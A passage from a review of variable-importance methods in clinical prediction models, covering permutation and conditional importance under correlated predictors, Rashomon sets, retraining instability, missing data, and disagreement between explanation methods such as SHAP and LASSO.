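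Hooker and Mentch compared linear regressions, random forests and neural networks. When the predictors were independent, all three types of model ranked them in the order of their coefficients. When predictors 1 and 2 had a correlation of 0.9, the linear regressions kept the correct order. The forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above predictors 3, 4 and 5, which have the same coefficient as the pair, and often above predictor 9, which has a larger one.

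In a second experiment, Hooker and Mentch lowered the coefficients of the correlated pair to 0.8, so both should have ranked below predictors 3 to 5. In small samples, the pair ranked too high even when the correlation was modest. Larger samples corrected this when the correlation was weak, but at high correlations the pair still ranked too high with 5,000 observations.

Hooker and Mentch tested models on an outcome that depends only on predictor 1, and included a second, irrelevant predictor that has a correlation of 0.9 with the first. Where there were data, the random forests' predictions correctly depended on predictor 1 alone. In the empty corners, where one predictor is high and the other low, each tree based its prediction on the nearest records, some of which had two high values and some two low ones. Shuffling the irrelevant predictor moved records into these corners and changed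 their predictions, which made that predictor appear important. Neural networks were also unreliable in the corners, where their predictions varied widely from one fitted network to the next.

The way forests grow adds to the problem. Strobl and colleagues point out that a tree chooses its first split by evaluating each predictor alone, so a useless predictor that is closely correlated with a useful one can be chosen. This is especially likely if only a few randomly selected predictors are available at each split and the useful one is not among them. Later splits take earlier ones into account, which reduces the useless predictor's advantage but doesn't remove it.

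These results seem to contradict those of Gregorutti and colleagues, whose forests gave correlated predictors lower scores. Much of the difference comes from what each simulation holds constant. Gregorutti and colleagues fix each predictor's correlation with the outcome, so its coefficient shrinks as the predictors become more correlated with each other. Hooker and Mentch fix the coefficients, so each correlated predictor's association with the outcome grows because it also reflects the other's effect. A filter applied to Hooker and Mentch's data would rank the correlated pair first, even above predictor 10.

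Whether the high rank of correlated predictors is an error therefore depends partly on the standard. The forests overrated the pair relative to the coefficients but underrated it relative to its association with the outcome. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* makes a similar point about genetic studies, where high scores for a cluster of correlated markers may help to locate the one that matters. This doesn't justify extrapolation, because a forest's prediction for a pregnant man provides no information about genes or patients.

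### Shuffling only among similar patients

Conditional permutation can prevent much of this extrapolation. Strobl and colleagues change only the shuffling and leave the rest of the calculation as it is for ordinary permutation importance. For creatinine, the shuffling works as follows:

1. Choose the predictors to hold roughly constant. Strobl and colleagues chose those whose correlation with the predictor of interest was at least 0.2, which here means urea and not age.
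2. Find the values at which the tree splits urea. If these are 20 and 40 mg/dL, sort the patients into three cells: below 20, from 20 to 40, and above 40.
3. Shuffle creatinine within each cell.

If the method holds several predictors constant, each cell is a combination of their ranges. A tree often applies a split to only some of its patients, but the method applies every split to all of them, which makes the cells smaller.

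In the worked case, swapping creatinine only between patients with exactly the same urea gives a conditional importance of 2 × 0.19 = 0.38, compared with 2.00 for ordinary shuffling. Age stays at 1.28 and moves into first place. This works only if patients are grouped into narrow ranges of urea. With a single split into high and low urea, creatinine still varies a lot within each half and scores 0.97. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) warns that with many predictors to hold constant, the ranges must be wide to contain enough patients, so some extrapolation remains.

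Strobl and colleagues compared ordinary and conditional permutation importance on 12 simulated predictors, four of which had pairwise correlations of 0.9. Ordinary permutation importance greatly overrated the correlated predictors, including one with no effect. With conditional permutation, correlated predictors with large coefficients scored about the same as independent ones with coefficients of the same size. Correlated predictors with little or no effect still scored somewhat too high, because the forest had used them too often.

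The change can be small in real data. In an analysis of 104 chemical properties of short protein fragments, Strobl and colleagues found that the few highest-scoring properties stood out under both methods. Among those just below, one moved from 11th to 7th.

Debeer and Strobl later found several faults in the original software. It used p-values to decide which predictors to hold constant, so it would hold more of them constant in a larger study even if the correlations were the same. It could also miss a U-shaped relation between two continuous predictors. Its scores varied more between simulated data sets than ordinary sampling would explain. Their new version chooses which predictors to hold constant separately for each tree, based on that tree's splits, and gives steadier scores. A paper that reports conditional importance should therefore name the software and version used.

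Hooker and Mentch prove that, for a linear regression, conditional importance is almost exactly twice refit importance. The worked case has the same ratio, with 0.38 to 0.19 for creatinine and 1.28 to 0.64 for age. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) includes a factor of one half in its definition of conditional importance. The factor doesn't change the order of predictors, but it matters when comparing scores between papers.

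Hooker and Mentch also compared conditional shuffling with three ways of refitting the model: without the predictor, with a shuffled copy of it, and with a conditionally shuffled copy. All four methods ranked the predictors in much the same order and lowered the ranks of the correlated pair. Maasland, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Models via Pairwise permutations algorithm*, found the same drop when they refitted gradient boosting models to similar data. Shuffling correlated predictors together restored the pair's rank, but it also made a useless predictor look important when it was correlated with a useful one.

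Shared information alone can produce a large gap between ordinary and conditional scores. Creatinine has an ordinary score of 2.00 and a conditional score of 0.38 even under the true equation, which predicts correctly for every combination of values. *TRIP* (2025) attributes such a gap in simulated data to inflation caused by extrapolation and offers a statistical test for it. A researcher needs evidence beyond the gap, such as this test, to show that a model's predictions become unreliable after shuffling.

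### Newer ways to avoid impossible patients

The common alternative to cells is to add shuffled prediction errors to predicted values. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can still produce impossible results. For example, if a patient's predicted creatinine is near the bottom of the range, adding a large negative error might push it below zero.

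Borgonovo and colleagues' first solution is to work with ranks. They convert each variable to a normal distribution by matching percentiles, so the median becomes 0 and the 97.5th percentile becomes 1.96. They predict, shuffle and add back on that scale, then convert the result to the original units, so even the most extreme result stays within the observed range. They prove that the new records follow the same joint distribution as the real ones if the variables are jointly normal after the conversion. Clinical data will often break this condition, for example when a test has a detection limit.

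Their second solution makes the same conversion but replaces shuffling with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the predictors that keep the relations among them but carry no extra information about the outcome. Their third instead moves each patient's value to the edges of a narrow interval around it and measures how much the prediction changes. It gives two scores, one based on the size of the change and the other on its slope.

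Borgonovo and colleagues tested these methods on the ten-predictor simulation of Hooker and Mentch. They first calculated what the correct conditional scores should be:

| Predictor | Coefficient | Correct score, all independent | Correct score, 1 and 2 correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.167 | 0.033 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 1 | 0.167 | 0.176 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 0.042 | 0.044 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.107 | 0.112 |
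| 9 | 1.2 | 0.240 | 0.253 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.375 | 0.395 |

The slightly higher values for predictors 3 to 10 in the last column are presumably due to numerical error, since their exact scores don't depend on the link between predictors 1 and 2.

By this standard, the correlated pair belongs below predictor 7, whose coefficient is half as large. Hooker and Mentch judged the same simulation by its coefficients and expected the pair to tie with predictors 3 to 5. Both papers conclude that forests rank the pair too high, but they differ on its correct rank.

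With rank-based shuffling and knockoffs, linear regressions and neural networks came close to the correct conditional scores. The random forests' scores varied more, perhaps because the forests predicted less well, explaining 85% of the variance in new data compared with about 99% for the other two. Under ordinary shuffling, only the forests inflated the importance of the correlated pair. Hooker and Mentch's neural networks did inflate correlated predictors, so the type of model alone doesn't determine how badly a model extrapolates.

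The interval method did worse by the conditional standard. The score based on the size of the change ranked the predictors incorrectly, but the slope-based score gave the correlated pair the same importance as predictors 3 to 5. This matched the coefficients, so the slope-based score would have passed Hooker and Mentch's test.

Borgonovo and colleagues also analysed house prices in 506 areas of Boston. The most distorted scores there came from a linear regression. Unlike the regressions in the simulation, it included products of pairs of predictors, which can become huge when shuffling combines values that never occur together. The share of land zoned for large plots had a permutation importance of about 220, although the total variance of the prices was only 84. Rank-based shuffling reduced the score to 0.72, and property tax and access to motorways moved to the top of the ranking. Knockoffs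 reduced the score only to 54. Random forests had the worst inflation in the simulation, but the one fitted to the Boston data was affected much less than the regression.

The same regression had explained 92% of the variance in prices in new areas, compared with 80% for the forest. A model can therefore predict real cases well and still make absurd predictions for impossible ones. Researchers who use logistic regression with interaction terms cannot assume that their permutation scores are reliable just because the model is a regression.

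SHAP had a similar problem with this model because it also combines values from different records. For one area with a predicted price of about $6,000, SHAP attributed +448, or $448,000, to property tax. Some of the artificial records used to calculate that figure had predicted prices near minus $1 million. If SHAP and permutation importance agree on a surprising predictor, both results may come from the same kind of impossible record.

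### What a conditional score can hide

Conditional importance can give a low score to a predictor that the model uses heavily. In the worked case, if the correlation between creatinine and urea rises from 0.9 to 0.99, creatinine's conditional importance falls from 0.38 to 0.04, even though the equation is unchanged and still relies on creatinine more than on any other predictor. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* calls this substantial underestimation and objects to conditional permutation because of it.

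The usual reply is that the two scores measure different things. A low conditional score correctly indicates that creatinine adds little to urea and age. Ewald and colleagues show that, for the best possible model, a conditional score above zero means that a predictor adds information to the others, whereas ordinary permutation importance supports that conclusion only under further assumptions. *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases in the literature* accepts that a high ordinary score for a predictor with no effect of its own is not simply wrong either, although it may surprise readers used to regression coefficients.

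Debeer and Strobl illustrate the choice between the two kinds of importance with a company that has developed two screening tests, A and B. If a clinic can afford only one test, it should choose the one more strongly associated with the disease. If the clinic already uses an established test, it should choose whichever of A and B adds more information to that test, which may not be the one more strongly associated with the disease. They treat the two kinds of importance as ends of a scale with no single correct position.

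This reply is convincing if a paper states which question it addresses. Conditional scores are also harder to estimate, as *xplainfi* points out, so a low score may reflect a poor model of how the predictors are related.

Both questions can arise on the same ward. If the hospital stopped measuring creatinine and refitted the model, the error in the worked case would rise by only 0.19. If a software fault attached creatinine results to the wrong patients, the error would rise by 2.00, because the fault would shuffle the values just as permutation does. The model would then receive records with high creatinine and low urea in practice, and any erratic predictions for them would endanger patients.

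## How the model, the sample and the data preparation change the ranking

Two researchers can fit almost equally accurate models to the same patients and still get different rankings. In the creatinine, urea and age case, splitting creatinine's weight equally between the two blood tests raised the squared error only from 1.00 to 1.05 but moved age to first place. With 100 test patients, a researcher usually can't tell which of the two models is more accurate.

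### The range of importance over near-equal models

Near-equal models are different models that predict practically equally well. They are common in clinical data: most of the radiomics models that Demircioğlu compared were statistically tied with the best one. Fisher and colleagues call a collection of them a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently. They start from a reference model, which could be a flowchart that an emergency room already uses, and include every model whose error is at most a chosen tolerance higher. For each predictor they then report a range:

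model class reliance of *j* = lowest to highest importance of *j* among all models with error ≤ reference error + tolerance

The range is easy to calculate for the worked case. These are the results for all linear models with an error of up to 1.05:

| Predictor | Permutation importance, true equation | Range of permutation importance | Range of conditional importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | 2.00 | 0.55 to 4.35 | 0.19 to 0.57 |
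| Age | 1.28 | 0.92 to 1.64 | 0.92 to 1.64 |
| Urea | 0 | −0.02 to 0.45 | 0 |

Creatinine reaches the top of its importance range in a model close to 1.5 × C − 0.5 × U + 0.8 × A. Few clinicians would find this model sensible, but it predicts as well as the even split. Creatinine's range includes all of age's range, so ordinary permutation importance cannot show which of the two matters more. Conditional importance can, because it is higher for age than for creatinine in every one of these models.

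Fisher and colleagues suggest looking at the two ends of the range separately. If the top end is low, no accurate model relies much on the predictor, and researchers can drop it with little loss of accuracy. If the bottom end is high, every accurate model needs it. In this example, every model needs creatinine to some extent, but none needs urea.

The tolerance is a judgement, and a small change in it can affect the ranking. Creatinine outranks urea in every model when the error limit is 1.05, but raising the limit to 1.06 admits a model in which urea scores 0.54 and creatinine 0.46. The range also covers only the type of model the researcher chose to consider, and Fisher and colleagues describe calculating it for neural networks as an open problem.

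*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compares the ranking from the single best small tree with the ranking from at least 10,000 trees that perform almost as well. The Kendall correlation between the two rankings was 0.71 in a diabetes data set, where the top five predictors were the same, but −0.22 in a banking data set. Using the best 100 trees instead of the single best tree raised the correlations to 0.89 and 0.64, so a modest number of models can capture much of the full set's ranking.

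Researchers can also count how often each predictor appears in the models that perform almost equally well. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) does this for the 1,000 best logistic models in simulated data with 1,000 highly correlated predictors. Predictor 599 took the place of predictor 600, but the two had similar importance scores, which suggests that they were nearly interchangeable, and this could not be seen from a single model that included only one of them.

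Clinical researchers have started to measure importance across many models that perform almost equally well. *A novel interpretable machine learning system to generate clinical risk scores* predicts early death or unplanned readmission from 41 candidate predictors. It reports each predictor's average importance, with an interval, across 350 randomly generated logistic models whose loss was within 5% of the minimum. Random sampling can miss the most extreme models, so these results describe typical importance, not the full range.

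*Machine learning based multimodel prediction of poor wellbeing*, a study of adults in Indian informal settlements, compares the SHAP rankings of its three best tree-based models. All three use gradient boosting, so even perfect agreement among them would be little evidence that a logistic regression would rank the variables the same way.

Different types of model sometimes agree on the strongest predictors. *Prediction of Hematopoietic Stem Cell Transplantation Related Mortality* used six algorithms to rank predictors of death within 100 days of a transplant. Disease stage, donor type and the treatment before the transplant were consistently the top three. The next three, including the recipient's age, varied considerably between algorithms.

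None of these comparisons accounts for unrecorded variables. Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2025), in *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, show the problem in data on loan defaults. The percentage of a borrower's accounts with a balance seemed clearly important when it was the only predictor, but the range of its importance included zero once they added others. Their method widens the set of models with near-equal performance to allow for unrecorded variables. But the researcher has to specify how much those variables could matter, and cannot check that guess against the recorded data.

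### Retraining the same type of model

Retraining can reorder predictors even when the type of model stays the same. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that with correlated predictors no ranking can have all of these properties:

- Faithful: it puts predictors in the order of the fitted model's importance scores.
- Stable: it is the same whichever model the training happens to produce.
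- Complete: it puts every pair of predictors in order, with no ties.

The proof assumes that training can produce one model in which creatinine scores higher than urea and another in which urea scores higher. A complete ranking has to put one of the two variables first. If the ranking is also stable, it puts the same variable first for both models, so it isn't faithful to one of them. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics.

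Stability is a strict requirement here because it means having one fixed ranking for every possible model. No fixed ranking can match two models that disagree, so it is more useful to ask how often retrained models disagree. Caraker and colleagues show that if two predictors are exactly interchangeable, either order is equally likely, so two retrained models rank them differently half the time.

Researchers trained 50 gradient boosting models with different random seeds on the Wisconsin breast cancer data, which describe the cell nuclei in 569 tumour samples with 30 measurements. They then ranked the measurements by SHAP. The perimeter and area of the largest nuclei have a correlation of 0.98, and their order flipped 48% of the time. But correlation alone did not cause flips. Another pair with a correlation of 0.82 flipped only 2% of the time because one measurement was clearly more important.

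Each seed also changed the test set, which exaggerated the effect of retraining. Of the 435 pairs, 162 flipped more than 10% of the time. When Caraker and colleagues kept the training and test sets the same, this fell to 102. When they also switched off the software's random subsampling, all 50 models gave identical rankings. With subsampling still off, training each model on a different 80% of the samples made 45 pairs unstable, so getting the same ranking twice from the same script is no evidence of stability.

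Caraker and colleagues then surveyed 77 public data sets, training 20 models on each. In 52 of the data sets (68%), at least one pair of correlated predictors switched order in the importance ranking more than 10% of the time. The share was 35% for data sets with fewer than 20 predictors and 93% for the rest. They also report instability in six of nine "healthcare-related" data sets, but those nine include one on software defects and one on how chemicals biodegrade.

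They call 68% a conservative lower bound because 20 models will often miss a pair that flips only slightly more than 10% of the time. But 68% could also be too high. By their own calculation, a pair with a true flip rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of crossing the 10% threshold by luck. If such pairs were independent, a data set with 30 of them would have about a 90% chance of being counted as unstable. The survey shows that unstable pairs are common, but it is weaker evidence of how many data sets have a ranking that is unreliable as a whole.

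Their remedy is to train many models, average each predictor's SHAP score over them, and report a tie where two predictors remain indistinguishable. The deployed model stays the same. They also estimate how many models it takes to reduce the chance of the wrong order to 5%:

number of models = 2.71 × (standard deviation of the difference between the two scores ÷ average difference)²

For the perimeter and area of the largest nuclei, the average difference is only 0.15 standard deviations, so the formula gives about 120 models. In their test, the flip rate for this pair fell from 45% with one model to 30% with averages of 25 models and to zero with averages of 50. The zero is probably an artefact, because they had trained only 50 models and every average of 50 would be the same. Their theory predicts a rate of about 14%. Averaging over seeds uses the same patients each time, so it cannot remove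 errors from an unusual sample.

The proof also applies to permutation importance because it uses no property specific to SHAP. In one comparison on the breast cancer data, 396 of the 435 pairs (91%) were unstable by permutation importance and 180 (41%) by SHAP. 175 pairs were unstable by both.

This does not show that permutation importance is more than twice as sensitive to retraining as SHAP. Changing the test set can affect permutation importance more, because it compares predictions with the test patients' outcomes and SHAP does not. Caraker and colleagues report the check with a fixed test set only for SHAP. Many of the 30 measurements also duplicate one another, so many permutation scores were probably close to zero, where small changes easily reverse the order. The 94% figure for a score modelled on Boruta is even harder to interpret, since Boruta is not designed to rank the predictors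 it confirms.

The type of model affects how much importance scores swing. Liang, Rewolinski and colleagues (2025) explain in *Local MDI+* that a decision tree typically picks one of several correlated predictors for an early split, which raises that predictor's score and lowers the others'. In gradient boosting, an early choice can affect all the later trees, whereas a random forest grows its trees independently. Caraker and colleagues argue that interchangeable predictors therefore get nearly equal scores in a large forest. Their order can still flip, but a reader who has the scores as well as the ranks can see that they are almost tied.

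### Predictors that matter only in combination

The choice of model changes the ranking most when predictors are informative only in combination. An example is a transplant complication that occurs whenever exactly one of the donor and recipient carries a marker found in half the population. On its own, neither person's marker is correlated with the complication, so a filter that tests predictors one at a time will drop both.

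A model with the correct rule is right for 100% of patients. Shuffling the donors' markers gives half of the patients the wrong donor status, and each wrong status reverses the prediction, so accuracy falls to 50%. Shuffling the recipients' markers has the same effect. Each marker therefore has a permutation importance of 50 percentage points. The two add up to 100 points, even though the model is only 50 points better than guessing, because each score includes the whole interaction.

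A logistic regression without an interaction term would predict a 50% risk for everyone, and both markers would have a permutation importance of zero. Forward selection would stop before adding either marker, since neither helps alone. Backward selection would keep both if it started from a model with both markers and their interaction.

A filter misses such a predictor completely only when the data are exactly balanced, which is rare in practice. If only 20% of people carried the marker, the complication would occur in 80% of recipients who carry it and 20% of those who don't, and a simple filter would find it. Filters are more likely to underrate a predictor that works in combination with another than to miss it entirely.

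A treatment that helps some patients and harms others raises the same problem. Fisher and colleagues show that a treatment's model reliance includes how much its effect varies between subgroups, as well as its average effect. For the best possible model, and with no unmeasured common causes of treatment and outcome:

model reliance = 1 + variance of treatment × (sum over treated and untreated patients of [average effect² + variance of effect]) ÷ unexplained variance of the outcome

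Suppose half the patients receive a drug, and the unexplained variance is 1. In both the treated and untreated groups, the drug's effect would be to lower a measure of kidney damage by 1 in half the patients and raise it by 1 in the other half. The average effect is zero, so comparing the two groups would show no average difference. But the variance of the effect is 1 in each group, so the model reliance is 1 + 0.25 × (1 + 1) = 1.5, which means that shuffling the treatment would raise the model's error by 50%.

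### Small samples and rare outcomes

Even a model of the right form can give the wrong ranking if it is fitted to too few patients. In the creatinine case, a linear regression fitted to 100 patients would rank age above creatinine in nearly one sample in five, even if the researcher measured permutation importance on a very large test set. With 1,000 patients, this would happen in about one sample in 500. The correlation between creatinine and urea causes most of the uncertainty, because a regression fitted to a small sample cannot reliably divide the weight between them.

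A small sample also makes it harder to rule models out. To be confident of including every model that is truly near-equal, Donnelly and colleagues increase the tolerance by an amount that depends on the sample size *n*. For an error between 0 and 1, the increase is:

√[ ln(number of near-equal models ÷ accepted chance of missing one) ÷ (2 × *n*) ]

With 10,000 near-equal models and a 5% chance of missing one, the increase is 0.11 for 500 patients and 0.011 for 50,000. If the error is the share of patients a model misclassifies, the smaller study has to include models up to 11 percentage points worse than its usual limit. This is a worst-case guarantee, so the real uncertainty will often be smaller.

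When an outcome is rare, even a large study may have few informative patients. Caraker and colleagues simulated ten predictors in two correlated groups and trained 30 models. Seven of the 20 correlated pairs were unstable when half the patients had the outcome, and all 20 were unstable when one in six did.

### Missing values and how researchers fill them in

Patients often lack some of the tests a model uses, and how researchers fill in the missing values can change which predictor ranks first. Suppose half of the creatinine values are missing at random and the model is still the true equation. If the researchers replace the missing values with the average, creatinine's permutation importance falls from 2.00 to 1.00, below age's 1.28. If they instead estimate each missing value from the patient's urea, its importance falls only to 1.81 and creatinine stays first.

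Refitting the model after replacing missing creatinine values with the average would also change urea's score. Urea adds nothing when creatinine is available, but it helps indicate kidney damage in patients whose creatinine is missing. The refitted model would therefore give urea some weight, and a reader might conclude that urea has an effect of its own.

Andrys-Ölek, Tworek and colleagues (2026), in *A feature-stable and explainable machine learning framework for trustworthy decision-making*, tested the effect of missing values in 568 patients with blood in their urine, some of whom had bladder cancer. They randomly removed 10%, 20% or 30% of the values and ranked the predictors again. Their own method, CACTUS, is designed for incomplete data, and they compared it with several standard methods, including the gradient boosting program LightGBM. These are the numbers of top-ten predictors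 that remained in the top ten after they removed 30% of the values:

| Patients | CACTUS | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9 | 6 |
| Men | 9 | 7 |
| Women | 7 | 6 |

CACTUS was more stable in all three groups, although by only one predictor among women. Andrys-Ölek and colleagues also measured how much the importance scores themselves changed. By that measure, a random forest was more stable than CACTUS when they analysed all the patients together.

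The choice of method affected the ranking more than missing values did. With complete data from all patients, the top-ten lists from CACTUS and LightGBM shared only four predictors. Years of smoking, which LightGBM ranked third, was not in the CACTUS list. Each method's results with 30% of the values missing were closer to its own complete-data results than the two methods' complete-data results were to each other.

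Random removal is also a mild test. In a hospital, doctors order creatinine tests for patients they are worried about, so a missing result can indicate lower risk. A model can learn this pattern, especially if researchers fill the gaps with an impossible value such as zero, and creatinine's importance then partly reflects doctors' decisions.

### The argument that filters are better because they are stable

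In *Revisiting AI Interpretability in Precision Oncology*, Oka and Takefuji (2026) recommend simple filters over machine-learning rankings because the filters were more stable. They used 1,936 molecular measurements from each of 705 breast cancer patients, 94 of whom had died. They ranked the measurements with seven methods, removed each method's top-ranked measurement, and ranked the rest again. A method counted as consistent only if the remaining measurements in its top 20 kept exactly the same order.

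Two filters passed. One ranked measurements by their Spearman correlation with survival, and the other ranked them by their variance, without using survival. Linear regression, LASSO, a random forest, gradient boosting and principal component analysis (which combines correlated measurements into a few summary variables) failed. Oka and Takefuji did not test permutation importance.

The filters were certain to pass this test because they score each measurement separately, so removing one cannot change the score of another. Oka and Takefuji acknowledge this, calling the result "an inevitable consequence of their methodological design". Passing therefore does not show that a filter ranks the measurements correctly, since an alphabetical ranking would also have passed.

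When a method considers predictors together, a change in their ranking can be correct. For example, creatinine's refit importance rises when urea is removed, because the model can no longer use urea in its place. A measure of added information should change in this case.

The pass-or-fail rule also classes both LASSO and gradient boosting as failures, although their results differed greatly. LASSO kept 18 of the 19 remaining measurements in its list, with the first five in the same order. Gradient boosting kept only four, which is a reason for caution about its ranking, since few measurements could replace all the others that dropped out.

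A fairer test would have changed the patients instead of the measurements. With 705 patients, a rank correlation has a standard error of about 0.04, so genes with similar correlations could easily change places in a new sample. The variance filter's ranking also depends on the units, because Oka and Takefuji did not put the measurements on a common scale. Expressing a measurement in units ten times smaller would multiply its variance by 100 and move it up the list.

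Predictive performance also gives the filters little support. Models built on each method's top 20 measurements had accuracies between 87.7% and 88.6%, while predicting that every patient survives would be right 86.7% of the time. The model using the variance filter's selection detected 22.6% of the deaths and the model using the random forest's selection detected 20.4%, a difference of about two patients out of 94.

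The two filters that passed also disagree almost completely about which genes matter, despite their stability. Their top-20 lists share only one gene, *ADH1B*.

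## What disagreement says about whether to trust a model

A clinician may trust a model's predictions, the published account of which variables it uses, or the claim that those variables cause the disease. Each needs different evidence. For example, a model can predict kidney injury well even when its importance ranking is misleading. An accurate ranking shows which variables the model uses, but the model may still have learned nothing about what causes the injury.

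### Predictions, explanations and claims about disease

Researchers test predictions by checking AUC and calibration in new patients. Neither measure uses a ranking of predictors, and no ranking can replace them. *A Comprehensive Review of Artificial Intelligence for Brain Tumor Analysis* warns that a model with coherent SHAP scores can still be biased, miscalibrated or unsafe.

Variable rankings can change a lot with little effect on predictions. In the creatinine, urea and age case, splitting creatinine's weight equally between creatinine and urea moves age to first place. The predictions typically differ from those of the true equation by only 0.22, on an outcome with a standard deviation of 1.6. They differ by more than 0.5 for about one patient in 40, when creatinine and urea are unusually far apart. Readers can therefore infer little about most patients' predictions from disagreement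 between the rankings, though it can help identify the few patients for whom the choice of model matters.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) separates disagreement between methods applied to one model from disagreement between equally accurate models. If two methods that should measure the same thing rank one model's predictors differently, it is unclear which ranking, if either, describes that model correctly. If two equally accurate models rely on different predictors, each ranking may be correct for its own model, but neither can be taken as a description of the disease.

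### Whether disagreement discredits an explanation

Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that current explanation methods cannot justify trust in an individual prediction and should not substitute for rigorous validation. In a reply, *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) summarise the group's reasoning, which is that a clinician often cannot tell whether an explanation makes sense for a particular patient and so falls back on intuition.

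Conflicting explanations make it harder to decide whether to trust a model. *Beyond the Single-Best Model* (2025) gives the example of two methods that explain the same cancer diagnosis differently, one by tumour size and the other by irregular cells. A biopsy would not settle which explanation is right, because it tests the diagnosis and not how the model reached it. Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* covers a 2021 *Science* article by Babic and colleagues, who call what clinicians gain from such explanations "ersatz understanding".

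*AI-driven analysis by identifying risk factors of VL relapse*, a study of leishmaniasis in patients with HIV, reports that Ghassemi and colleagues see a use for explanations in troubleshooting and auditing models. Most rankings of clinical predictors can serve this purpose because they describe a whole group of patients. The sceptical argument applies mainly to showing a ranking at the bedside as a reason to believe a prediction.

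Cinà and colleagues reply that hospitals can use both validation and explanation. They argue that thorough validation should happen anyway, and that explanations can help developers discard a clinically implausible model before an expensive trial. They add that doctors already weigh conflicting evidence, such as a scan that suggests an infection and blood tests that do not. This comparison is only partly convincing, because doctors know roughly how often a scan or a blood test is wrong, but nobody has comparable error rates for explanation methods.

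Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that most reported disagreement is not evidence of a fault at all. Different methods calculate different quantities, so "it would be strange if they agreed". By their principle, a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share the same assumptions, such as what it means for a predictor to be absent. They propose four steps:

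1. Check that both methods explain the same output and define the predictors in the same way.
2. Check that they treat absent predictors in the same way and compare the patient with the same reference values.
3. Measure each method's approximation error by running a longer, more precise calculation.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the earlier checks do not account for the difference.

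Sarpong and Commey write about explanations of single predictions, but the steps also work for rankings. Markus and colleagues' comparison of permutation importance and SHAP fails the first check, because permutation importance explains lost accuracy and SHAP explains the predictions themselves. Two permutation rankings of the same model on the same patients pass the first two checks. If they differ, the researcher can increase the number of shuffles to see whether chance is the reason.

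The principle is sound as a test for faults, but a disagreement that fails the checks can still be useful. In the worked case, the gap between creatinine's ordinary and conditional importance reflects how much of its information urea also carries, which is relevant when deciding whether to drop a blood test.

Others treat consistency as a condition of trust. *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* (2023) makes it one of three criteria, along with whether explanations suit the clinical task and whether they affect the workflow. Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, include it among 14 items that developers should assess and report. The best argument for this position is that clinicians cannot check an explanation directly, and a result that holds when the method changes is at least less likely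 to be an artefact of one method. The checklist also allows for harmless differences, such as when one method emphasises respiratory rate and another oxygen flow, since both point to a breathing problem.

However, developers can produce agreement deliberately. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train a model so that explanation methods agree more about it, and developers can adjust how much disagreement remains. A hospital that required agreement could end up buying models trained to produce it. *XALIGN* (2026), which presents a tool for comparing explanations, also cautions that agreement does not make a model correct, fair or causally valid.

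### How people respond to conflicting explanations

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees judged disagreement by which predictors ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the prediction. Nearly all thought the scores could not be compared across methods.

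Krishna and colleagues then showed 25 academics and industry practitioners conflicting explanations of a neural network that predicted a criminal risk score from seven variables. When KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, was one of the options, participants chose it 67% of the time. They chose Gradient × Input, which uses the model's sensitivity to small changes in each variable, 7% of the time. About a third of the reasons they gave were about a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were about how well the explanation matched their intuition.

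Only 14 participants reported meeting such disagreements in their own work. Seven had personal rules for choosing a method, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two suggested measuring how faithfully each explanation reflected the model. The paper's headline figure, that 86% used arbitrary rules or did not know what to do, therefore refers to 12 of these 14 people, none of whom were recruited as clinicians.

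A developer who chooses the explanation that matches intuition defeats one of the main purposes of explanations. For *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed ten intensive care and emergency clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto, and asked the intensive care staff to imagine an alarm for imminent cardiac arrest in a patient who had not seemed at risk. Clinicians wanted to know which variables lay behind a prediction so that they could compare it with their own judgement, especially when the two differed. They could not make that comparison properly if the developer had already discarded the more surprising explanation.

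Brankovic, Huang and colleagues, in *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed Using EMR*, compared explanations with clinical knowledge directly. One of their tasks was to predict whether an adult on a hospital ward would trigger a deterioration alert within eight hours. They used SHAP for a gradient boosting model, coefficients for LASSO, and deep Taylor decomposition, which traces a neural network's output back through its layers, for a neural network. These were the top five predictors:

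| Rank | SHAP | LASSO coefficients | Deep Taylor decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Length of stay | Length of stay | Level of consciousness |
| 2 | Oxygen saturation | Oxygen saturation | Oxygen flow rate |
| 3 | Systolic blood pressure | Number of systolic pressure readings | Number of measured events |
| 4 | Number of recorded vital signs | Number of respiratory rate readings | Number of recorded vital signs |
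| 5 | Minimum oxygen saturation | Diastolic blood pressure | Oxygen saturation |

Only oxygen saturation appears in all three lists. Brankovic and colleagues call the match with clinical knowledge reasonable but inconsistent across methods. In a second task, predicting children's readmission to hospital, LASSO's top five included only one of the predictors that senior administrators had suggested, although clinicians tend to accept regression models such as LASSO more readily than other models. Each method explained a different model, so the differences in results could come from the explanation method, the model or both.

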